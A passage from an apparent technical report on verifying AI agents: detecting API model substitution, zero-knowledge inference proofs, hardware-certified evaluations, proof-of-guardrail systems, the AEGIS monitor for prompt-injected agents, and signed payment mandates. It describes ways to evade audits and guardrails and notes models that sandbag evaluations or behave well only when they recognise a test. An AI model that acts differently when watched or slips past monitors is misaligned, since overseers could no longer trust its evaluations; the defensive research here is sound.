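A provider can pass a test by serving the claimed model only to suspected auditors. It can compare each incoming request with a list of well-known benchmark questions, send anything suspicious to the claimed model and send everything else to a cheaper one. A provider that exposes log probabilities could also supply genuine ones only when it suspects an audit. Some tests require asking the same question fifty times, which makes the auditor easier to spot.

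*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to be hard for the provider to detect. The auditor sends the API ordinary-looking requests, one call per prompt, then generates about 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the claimed model and ranks the API's answer among them. If the API is running the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The repeated sampling happens on the auditor's own machine, where the provider can't see it.

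Honest providers choose their own temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), penalise repetition, and add default instructions, usually without saying so. A test that compares an API with a single reference copy can wrongly flag any of these choices as a substitution. If the auditor makes the test more tolerant, it detects fewer real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated both model equality testing and the rank-based test to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests for short answers, neither test detected a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of the requests.

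The paper's method uses the fact that honest settings tend to shift every answer a little, while partial substitution adds individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor first scores each answer by how many standard deviations more improbable it is under the claimed model than that model's usual output. Next, the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero, which removes most of the shift across the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, and the provider fails if there are more of them than honest settings would normally produce.

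*API-TAIL* tested this on two open-weight models. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 settings, when a provider substituted 10% of answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

But the test detected the previous release of a Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, only 7% of the time when that release supplied a quarter of the longer answers. A provider that quietly delays an upgrade may be harder to catch than one that switches to an unrelated model.

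### Running the request again

The auditor would need fewer statistics if it could rerun a request and get the same answer. But a rerun rarely reproduces the answer exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers.

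Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for small differences. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a number called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce it. Suppose the candidates for a delivery day are "Monday", with a score of 2.0, and "Tuesday", with 1.5, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9:

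Monday: 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1  
Tuesday: 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4

The answer should be "Tuesday", and a rounding difference of 0.01 wouldn't change that. If the provider returned "Monday", the auditor would record a gap of 0.3. A single gap is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens.

When providers were honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but they needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes. To detect the smallest changes to one of the models, the auditor also needed the same type of hardware and software as the provider.

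A provider can supply more evidence by recording some of the model's internal values, called activations, as it generates an answer. According to *VeriLLM* (2025), a provider using the TOPLOC scheme records the 128 largest values in the final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. An auditor then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens.

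Activations show that the model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write the answer with a small model, then run the answer once through the advertised model and record the activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to pay for this run removes the incentive to cheat, but they note that reading a finished text is often three to five times as efficient as generating one, so cheating may still save money.

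All these methods require somebody to hold the weights. If Marlow's agent uses an open-weight model, Marlow can choose the checker but has to show it the full input, including the system prompt, which contains Marlow's lowest acceptable price. If the model is closed, only the developer or someone it trusts with a copy can check it. *VeriLLM* objects that TOPLOC's trusted checker brings back the central authority that such schemes are meant to avoid.

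### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted checker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can then confirm that the committed model produced the answer. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so nobody has to trust a chip maker (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

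Most of a language model's work is multiplying numbers and adding the products, and a method called sumcheck can verify a huge sum without redoing the addition. In a small example, one step of the model adds the products 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the provider claims the total is 10. The formula 3 + x − 2y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

The provider first adds up the formula over both values of y and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The checker confirms that this gives 4 + 6 = 10 when x is 0 and 1, then picks a random value for x, say 5, which gives 14. The provider puts 5 into the original formula and sends 8 − 2y. The checker confirms that this gives 8 + 6 = 14, then picks a random value for y, say 3, which gives 2. Finally, the provider uses its commitment to prove the value of the original formula at x = 5 and y = 3:

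3 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 2

The numbers agree, so the checker accepts the total. If the provider had claimed 11, it would have had to send a false formula in some round. A false line crosses the true one at no more than one point, and the checker picks from so large a range that it would almost certainly pick a different point. Adding four numbers directly would be quicker, but each round halves the remaining terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

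A proof takes little computation to check but an enormous amount for the provider to produce. Graphics processors are designed for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while some proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues collected the following proving times.

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
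| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 0.39 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | About 0.68 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and at different security levels, so the table isn't a ranking. The last figure comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

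Older estimates of proving time can look much worse. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That figure comes from multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000, as if each token needed its own proof. But the 803 seconds covered a single pass over 2,048 tokens, and some newer systems prove a whole generated answer at once.

Proving is also getting faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a better graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 24 seconds. Marlow could wait that long before sending a quote, but an agent may call its model dozens of times to prepare one. Sable's proofs don't yet hide the weights, so they can't be used for a closed model.

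Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that these systems usually prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers serve one that uses rounded decimals. The two versions can choose different tokens, in which case an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. Song, an independent researcher, proposes recording the real calculation and proving only randomly chosen parts of it, with an allowance for rounding.

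If a fraction σ of the calculation is bad, the chance that k random samples all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. For σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. It has to be that small because a dishonest provider could keep generating new proofs until the samples missed the bad parts. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success would be below 1 in a trillion.

With these default settings, however, a provider could substitute just under half the tokens in every answer and always pass. Catching a provider that substitutes a tenth of the tokens requires increasing each set of samples from 105 to 691, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

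*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up some certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals only some of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. But the faster method assumes that different models have distinguishable intermediate values, which is weaker support than cryptography provides.

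### A mark in the reasoning summary

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a check that requires neither a proof nor rerunning the model. It uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that many services show beside the final answer. An auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model and trains a small adapter that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts those words in a summary and checks whether the number is normal for the claimed model.

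The system, SUMMARK, caught at least 87% of substituted summaries in every test between different models, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Shuffling sentences or deleting words made almost no difference, but translating the summary into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a provider that trained its own adapter on genuine summaries could make a substitute pass 63% of the time.

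The provider has to cooperate by using the auditor's adapter, and the mark appears only in the summary. If a provider writes the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one, the summary will pass, but the clinic still won't know which model wrote the answer.

### Using checks alongside a signed claim

The clinic cannot easily run most of these tests itself, because it sees only what Marlow's agent sends, and Marlow's instructions affect every word. Marlow can test its reseller directly, and the issuer of a provenance attestation could require access to the same endpoint before signing.

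A detailed attestation makes such tests more powerful. If it gives the version, numerical precision, temperature and thinking budget, the auditor has to allow for fewer legitimate variations and can set a stricter threshold. The attestation also prevents the provider from attributing a failed test to a routine change of settings.

A few checks can make cheating risky. Suppose an auditor picks 30 answers at random and can recognise every substituted one. The auditor would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of catching a reseller that substitutes 10% of its answers. The chance falls to 26% if the reseller substitutes only 1%, though it would also save much less. These figures assume that the reseller can't tell which answers the auditor will check.

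Passing a test doesn't guarantee that the claimed model will answer the next request, because the reseller can switch models as soon as the audit ends. In their shadow API audit, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. An attestation that relies on such tests should therefore give their dates and expire soon after the last one.

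A single failed test can be a false alarm. If an issuer runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on forty honest sellers, it should expect to flag two of them. The issuer would do better to repeat the test with new prompts and ask the seller for an explanation before withdrawing an attestation.

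## Certificates for tested or enforced properties

Even if the clinic is sure which model Marlow's agent runs, it doesn't know how often that model reads an order correctly, or whether anything stops the agent from selling gloves that don't exist. Developers often publish test scores in a model card, a short document that also covers a model's training and intended uses, but they write these cards themselves.

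Trusted hardware can provide better evidence by signing a result along with a measurement of the program that produced it. The result might be a test score or a record that a particular filter checked a particular reply.

### Scores measured inside the hardware

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to make model cards checkable. Its TEE runs a Python program called a measurer. To certify accuracy, the measurer hashes the model and the test data as it reads them, then runs the test and calculates the score. The hardware signs the two hashes and the score, together with a measurement of the measurer.

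The clinic's software checks the signature, then checks a list of which properties each measurer may certify. Without that list, Marlow could write a measurer that always reports 99%, run it on genuine hardware and get a valid signature. The clinic also needs someone it trusts to confirm that the hash of the test data belongs to a respectable test, since Marlow could otherwise use ten easy questions.

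The same system can sign the hashes of a model, an input and an output. If the model's hash matches the one listed with the score, the clinic knows the answer came from the model that received that score.

Certifying accuracy added at most 0.35% to the time a test took. The proportional increase was larger for single answers. For the smallest model, attestation added about 30 milliseconds to a job that took less than one. Duddu and colleagues reduced this to 0.88 milliseconds by attesting a signing key once and using it for every answer. For their largest model, the reduction was only from 127 to 102 milliseconds, because the software still hashed the whole model each time. That model had fewer than 15 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

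Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended the method to language models on an Intel TDX machine with an H100 GPU. Large datasets may not fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap a record after the software has hashed the file. The system therefore hashes each record when it reads it. But training software reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by multiplying the records' hashes together and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and a prime of 11:

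3 × 5 × 7 mod 11 = 6  
7 × 3 × 5 mod 11 = 6

If the owner replaces the second record with one whose hash is 8, the result is 3. Each record's hash also covers its position, so the owner can't supply record 9 when the software requests record 4. The real prime has 2,048 bits.

A certificate for a test score covers the model, the tokenizer, the test data, the score and the GPU's own report. Other certificates cover fine-tuning, compression and chat sessions, so a buyer could follow matching hashes from an answer back to the original model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, certification took about 1% to 2.5% of the running time with the data in memory and 8% to 11% with the data on disk. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, certifying a single question tripled the running time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because of hashing. Certifying a session of 50 questions increased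 the running time from 227 to 256 seconds.

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness." If a developer trains a model with a faulty version of a privacy technique, the certificate will accurately record that the developer used that code.

### Secret questions for a secret model

A developer that has seen a test's questions can train its model to answer them. An auditor can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, but then it needs access to the model, which the developer may want to keep secret too. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let the two sides meet inside a TEE. Their protocol has three steps:

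1. **Preparation (optional).** The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, which makes a compressed copy and signs a statement linking the two versions' hashes.
2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE proves which software it started and supplies a public key. The developer uses the key to send the model, and the auditor uses it to send the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes one overall score in a public log, with the hashes of the model, program and questions.
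3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches the published result and loads the model, stopping if the hash doesn't match. It returns each answer with a signed statement that links the model, prompt, answer and score.

The clinic can rebuild the TEE's software from its published source and compare the measurements. It then checks that the model's hash matches the log and that the audit's hashes belong to an approved version. It never sees the questions, so it has to trust whoever approved them.

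The prototype ran a compressed Llama model on ordinary processors, so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. The price was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for ordinary processors without the protection.) Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

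Under the protocol, a developer can also audit a compressed copy of a model but serve the full version. The signed link proves that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and an uncompressed one scored 58.9%, although some other settings also differed. Their rates of toxic replies were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A buyer should therefore check whether a score belongs to the model it is using or to a compressed copy.

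### Proof that a guardrail ran

Marlow might prefer to certify a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. An operator can advertise a guardrail and then switch it off, and its customers may not notice until something goes wrong. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an operator prove the guardrail ran.

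The operator places an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper before the operator adds its private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. For each message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and has the hardware sign a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the message and reply. The customer checks the signature, then compares the report with the measurement expected from the published code and a hash of the customer's own copy of the conversation. Marlow could do this without revealing its system prompt or lowest acceptable price.

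Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as the model and an Amazon TEE. In their demonstration on Telegram, anyone chatting with the agent could ask it for a proof. They then simulated three kinds of tampering.

| What they changed | What the check found | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed report | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
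| The reply shown to the user | Wrong hash | 100 of 100 |

The system caught every change, but these were all changes that hashes and signatures should catch. None of the tests involved an agent trying to escape the guardrail from inside the TEE. If the agent could run its own commands there, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the wrapper's measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and other files that can't run as programs, which would rule out some of the custom code that operators write for their agents.

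Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and a customer could check one in about 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary one, because the whole guardrail and its operating system had to fit in memory. That is still less than $5 a day, which a wholesaler could easily afford.

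The bigger problem is the guardrail's accuracy. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a content filter, on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between people and AI systems. It caught 54% of the unsafe items (its recall), and 59% of the items it flagged really were unsafe (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

This filter would miss about 46 out of 100 unsafe items, and the operator could attach a valid proof to each of those 46. The second guardrail, Loki, searches the web to check factual claims. It caught 81% of the false claims but rejected 39% of the true ones.

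Llama Guard also ran on an outside service, so the hardware could prove that the wrapper called the filter but not which weights the service used. Jin and colleagues leave the customer to decide whether to trust such services.

The paper warns operators not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof that the agent is safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest operator can test wording on its own copy until something gets through. In the paper's example, a financial news agent gives misleading advice and still presents a valid proof. The paper recommends that customers insist on guardrails that researchers consider best practice, though most customers will have to rely on the researchers' judgement.

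A content filter wouldn't help the clinic, since "200 boxes in stock" contains nothing offensive. A guardrail that compared each quote with Marlow's stock database would be more useful, but Marlow controls the database.

### Evaluators as notaries

An independent evaluator could also test Marlow's agent and sign the results, without any special hardware. Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agent markets need something like this. If buyers can't tell reliable agents from unreliable ones, they will give them all the same middling trust. Sellers of reliable agents then earn nothing extra for their effort, so they stop trying and average quality falls. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970.

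In Mittal's model, honest advertising is more profitable once a false claim costs more to keep up than it brings in. If Marlow can make £100 by exaggerating its agent's accuracy, a test that costs £20 to fool won't stop it, but a £150 deposit might, if Marlow would certainly lose it for exaggerating.

Under this scheme, the clinic has to trust the evaluator instead of Marlow. Mittal proposes that the evaluator act as a notary rather than a judge, running a public benchmark with a stated random seed and signing the full transcript so that anyone can rerun or spot-check the test. A public log stores the transcripts. Evaluators can post deposits to compensate customers they mislead, and customers can compare an evaluator's predictions with their own results. A clinic that trusts no evaluator can still send the agent a few tasks whose answers it already knows.

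Mittal admits several weaknesses. A seller and an evaluator can profit from collusion until customers have seen enough bad results. A log can expose an invented transcript but not a biased choice of tests. Rerunning tests costs money, and some abilities are too expensive to retest, so customers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of them. The proposal is also theoretical, with no new measurements.

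Reruns are harder still because a language model's answers can vary even with randomness turned off. An honest rerun might score 90% instead of 91%, so a small difference wouldn't prove fraud. If the questions are public, a seller can also prepare its agent for the test. Schnabl and colleagues avoid that by keeping the questions secret, but then outsiders can't rerun the audit and must rely on the hardware.

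### Records of what the agent did

The methods so far certify a test or a single reply. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that certifies an agent's actions while it works. AEGIS protects shared research computers from agents that have valid credentials but have been compromised by prompt injection.

In AEGIS, each agent starts with a signed profile tied to its authorised job. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and sets limits on data, memory and running time. A monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens files, connects to other computers or starts programs. Every second, the monitor signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend the job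 or end it. The verifier also keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes are detectable.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks on a real machine, running each three times. It detected all twelve attempts, typically after half a second, by which time the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. In a separate simulation, six harmless workflows with 42 actions produced no false alarms. The tests were small, and the defence depended on having the right rules. In the simulation, removing any one of four specialised checks caused AEGIS to miss the matching attack. With only basic rules about file locations, it missed all four.

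The guarantee is therefore only as good as the profile, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. AEGIS also relies on the assumption that the operating system's core and the monitor are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when a university monitors agents on its own computers. But if Marlow ran the monitor on its own server, Marlow could falsify the evidence, so the clinic would want an independent host to run the monitor.

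AEGIS also wouldn't catch an ordinary lie. If Marlow's agent is allowed to email customers, it could tell the clinic that an empty warehouse is full while using only an approved tool and an approved address.

### Tests and references

None of this evidence is equivalent to a reference in FIRE, where a past customer rates a real deal.

| Evidence | What it describes | What a customer's reference would add |
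|---|---|---|
| Property card or attestable audit | A model's score on a fixed test | How Marlow's own agent handled an order |
| Notary's transcript | An agent's answers to test tasks | Whether a real customer was satisfied |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The filter applied to one reply | Whether the reply was true |
| AEGIS log | The agent's actions during real jobs | Whether the goods arrived |

The AEGIS log comes closest because it covers real work, but it records whether the agent stayed within its limits, not how well it served anyone. A test score does measure quality, but if the clinic entered it in FIRE as a large set of ratings, it could outrank Marlow's four references from real customers, mainly because test tasks are easy to repeat. Suppose the agent gets 455 of 500 test tasks right, and the clinic counts each success as +1 and each failure as −1. The average is 0.82, and the 2004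 formula gives it a reliability of about 0.84, compared with only 0.475 for Marlow's references.

The clinic would do better to use the score in a role rule. It had made up the rule's expected value, and a good score on a relevant test would give it some basis for that value.

### From the test to the order

A test score predicts how the agent will handle the clinic's order only if it is the same agent that was tested. The certificates from Duddu, Chantasantitam, Schnabl and their colleagues identify the model but not Marlow's system prompt. A measurer could run Marlow's complete agent on simulated orders, since Duddu and colleagues' method can certify anything a Python program can measure. The certificate would then also have to cover the prompt and tools, and Marlow would need a new test after every edit. Mittal's scheme discards old evidence when the seller changes the model behind its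 agent. This works better with a hardware report, because the seller could otherwise change the model without disclosing it.

The test also has to resemble the job. Suppose the agent handles 500 simulated orders without a mistake. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The clinic could then be fairly confident that the agent fails in fewer than 6 orders per 1,000, but only for orders like those in the test. If every test order was for ten boxes, the result is weak evidence about how the agent would handle an order for 200, and a score on MMLU's 57 subjects is even weaker evidence about how it would sell gloves.

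A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability. A seller would benefit from the opposite, an agent that is careful only when tested. Suppose an agent quotes honestly 98% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If it recognises every test task, its certificate will show 98%. If it recognises half of them, the certificate will show 84%, still well above the 70% that customers get. Attestation can't detect this, because the same weights and code run in both cases.

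Secret questions help only if they also look like ordinary work. The clinic could follow Mittal's suggestion and include a few enquiries that read like its normal orders but whose answers it already knows. For example, it could ask for a glove size the manufacturer has stopped making and see whether Marlow's agent offers to deliver it by Tuesday.

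## Know-your-agent checks and signed mandates in payments

People who pay by card rarely test a shop before buying; if something goes wrong, they ask their bank for the money back. The bank then has to find out what the customer agreed to, which is harder when an agent placed the order. Payment companies were therefore among the first to build know-your-agent (KYA) checks, which establish an agent's identity, its operator or principal, and its authority.

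### Who pays for a bad purchase

Suppose a shopper named Ruth asks an agent to buy running shoes and receives a pair she doesn't want. She tells the bank that issued her card that she never approved the purchase. The bank can reverse the payment (a chargeback), and the shop may then lose both the money and the shoes. The shop can argue that Ruth's agent had her permission, but its only evidence is the agent's own claim.

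Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for Google's AP2. If an agent clicks instead, any loss could fall on the shopper, the company behind the agent, the shop, the bank or the payment processor. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification for recording a shopper's instructions, likewise says that nobody in the transaction can verify that the agent did what the shopper wanted.

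The payments industry moved early on agent checks and signed mandates partly because a disputed payment has an exact amount that somebody has to lose. Card networks also already decided which banks and payment firms may take part, so keeping a register of approved agents was a fairly small step. But neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent determines who bears the loss. Both leave dispute resolution out of scope and only supply evidence to the people who handle it.

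### Recognising an approved agent

Before a shop can consider Ruth's instructions, it has to distinguish her agent from a malicious bot. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen explain how their company, Cloudflare, helped Visa and Mastercard apply Web Bot Auth, the system of signed web requests described earlier, to shopping agents.

Visa launched its version, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. Mastercard's is called Agent Pay. An operator registers its agent with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. Cloudflare can check the agent's signed requests on the shop's behalf, in seven steps:

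1. Confirm that the request has a signature.
2. Find the agent's public key, in the directory if necessary.
3. Confirm that the signature hasn't expired.
4. Confirm that nobody has recently used the same nonce.
5. Read the tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
6. Rebuild the exact text that the agent signed.
7. Verify the signature with the public key.

In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature is valid for an hour, and the nonce prevents replays within that time. The sample mistakenly uses the tag "web-bot-auth" instead of "agent-browser-auth", the tag meant for browsing agents, so a strict checker would reject it at step 5.

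The sample signature covers the shop's domain and the page address, but not the contents of an order, so payment details need their own protection. Mastercard tells shops to check both a separate signature on the payment data and an ID token that links the shopper to a customer account. Visa's protocol has a similar division. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of information an agent sends: whether it wants product details or a purchase, whether the shopper already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment data.

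Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that checking the signature ensures that the agent is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source." This claims too much, because the signature covers a request, not the agent's model or instructions. Whether the source is trustworthy depends on how carefully Visa examined the operator before registering it.

Cloudflare also plans a setting that lets every registered agent past a website's other bot defences. Shops would lose fewer sales to false alarms, but anyone who stole a registered agent's key would get past them too.

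### Two mandates, open and closed

A registered agent's signature doesn't record what Ruth told the agent to buy. AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, does this with mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and places the order.
- The merchant signs the contents of the cart and supplies the goods.
- The credential provider, often a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. ("Credential" here means something like a card number, so "wallet" is clearer.)
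- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen that shows Ruth what she is agreeing to and obtains her approval.

One company can fill several of these roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The other roles may use one, but deterministic code must do the checking. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The injection tests on Omega, described earlier, support that assumption.

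A *checkout mandate*, which goes to the merchant, covers what the agent buys. A *payment mandate*, which goes to the wallet, the processor, and any card network involved, covers how the agent pays. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the broader Universal Commerce Protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, while a closed one authorises a particular purchase. If Ruth is present at the end, she sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates herself. If she is absent, she approves open mandates in advance and the agent signs the closed ones later.

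| Document | Who signs if Ruth is present | Who signs if Ruth is absent | Who checks it at purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Not needed | Ruth | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | Not needed | Ruth | Wallet, network, processor |
| Closed checkout mandate | Ruth | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | Ruth | Agent | Wallet, network, processor |

"Ruth" in this table can refer to either of two signing arrangements. In the first, a bank or similar issuer has already given her a credential containing her public key, and the trusted surface signs with her private key. The same credential works with any number of agents. In the second, the company that provides the agent displays the mandate, gets Ruth's approval and signs with the company's own key.

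The second arrangement is simpler for Ruth, but every merchant has to decide which agent companies to believe. If an agent company signed a mandate Ruth had never seen, all the checks would still pass. An operator credential matters a great deal here because the merchant relies on the operator's word instead of the customer's signature.

### Buying the shoes

On Monday, Ruth tells her agent that she wants running shoes for at most $120, from Alder or Finch, before Friday. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and turns her request into limits that ordinary software can check:

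- **Merchant:** Alder or Finch.
- **Item:** one pair of Kestrel 4s or Kestrel 5s, in Ruth's size.
- **Amount:** at most 12,000 cents.
- **Payment date:** no later than Thursday.

The mandate leaves out some of what Ruth meant. AP2 checks items by their identifiers, so the limit can't be "running shoes", and before Ruth leaves, the agent has to decide which pairs are acceptable. The date limit applies to the payment, not the delivery. If Ruth needs the shoes for a race on Friday morning, an agent that pays on Thursday night will have kept to the mandate even if they arrive too late.

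Companies can define extra limits, such as a delivery date. A merchant that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and can then ask that Ruth approve the order herself. This rule is safe, but it makes a new limit of little use until many merchants support it.

Even familiar limits can be set incorrectly. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one example in its documentation gives the maximum as 100.50. A programmer who followed that example and entered 120, meaning $120, would authorise only $1.20.

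Ruth approves the limits and goes to work. The signatures and checks then follow the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The trusted surface signs both open mandates with Ruth's key. Each contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, which ties the two together.
2. On Wednesday, the agent puts a pair of Kestrel 4s in its cart at Alder for $119. Alder signs the cart. Suppose the hash of the signed cart is 52.
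3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the number 52, and each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
4. The wallet checks Ruth's signature on the open payment mandate, takes the agent's public key from it and uses that key to check the closed one. It confirms that $119 is within the limit, that Alder is an allowed payee and that it isn't yet Friday. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
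5. Alder checks the signatures on the two checkout mandates in the same way. It hashes its current version of the cart, gets 52, and confirms that the shoes and the merchant are on Ruth's lists.
6. Alder's processor checks the payment mandates that came with the token and confirms that they also refer to cart 52.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and Alder signs one for the order.

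If Alder raises the price to $129 after step 3, the cart's hash changes and no longer matches the mandates. If a thief copies the open mandates, he can't close them without the agent's private key.

Checking the item is easy for one pair of shoes but harder for an order with alternatives. Suppose Ruth wants two pairs. The first can be Kestrel 4s or 5s, but the second must be Kestrel 5s. The cart contains one pair of each. A poorly written program might assign the 5s to the first requirement, leaving only the 4s for the second, and reject a valid order.

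AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the largest number of items that the program can match to requirements at the same time. The order passes only if

largest match = quantity required = quantity in the cart

In this example, all three numbers are 2. If Alder's agent slips a $1 cleaning kit into the cart, the last number becomes 3 and the order fails, even if Ruth could afford the kit.

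### What each party gets to see

Alder doesn't need to know that Ruth would also have bought from Finch. AP2 hides this with *selective disclosure*, which lets the agent reveal part of a signed document while the signature remains checkable.

The software adds a long random string to each merchant's entry and hashes the result, and Ruth signs the list of hashes. At checkout, the agent sends Alder its own entry and random string. Alder hashes them and finds the result in the signed list. Alder sees only the hash of Finch's entry and can't confirm a guess about that entry without its random string. The trusted surface can also add decoy hashes so that Alder can't tell how many other merchants Ruth listed.

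The payment companies see a hash of the cart, not the shoes in it. Ruth's $120 limit is in the payment mandate, which is meant for them and not for the merchant. This is useful because a shop that knew her limit could raise its price to $119. But AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor. Alder might then see the limit after the price of this pair is set, and could use it to price her next pair.

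Mastercard published Verifiable Intent with Google in March 2026 and aligned it with AP2. It uses selective disclosure too, and sets out the whole chain of authority in layers. When the shopper is absent, Mastercard's draft has three, the last in two parts:

| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wallet or other credential provider | Ruth's email address, the last digits of her card and her device's public key | About a year |
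| 2 | Ruth's device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3a | Agent | Final payment details, for the card network | About 5 minutes |
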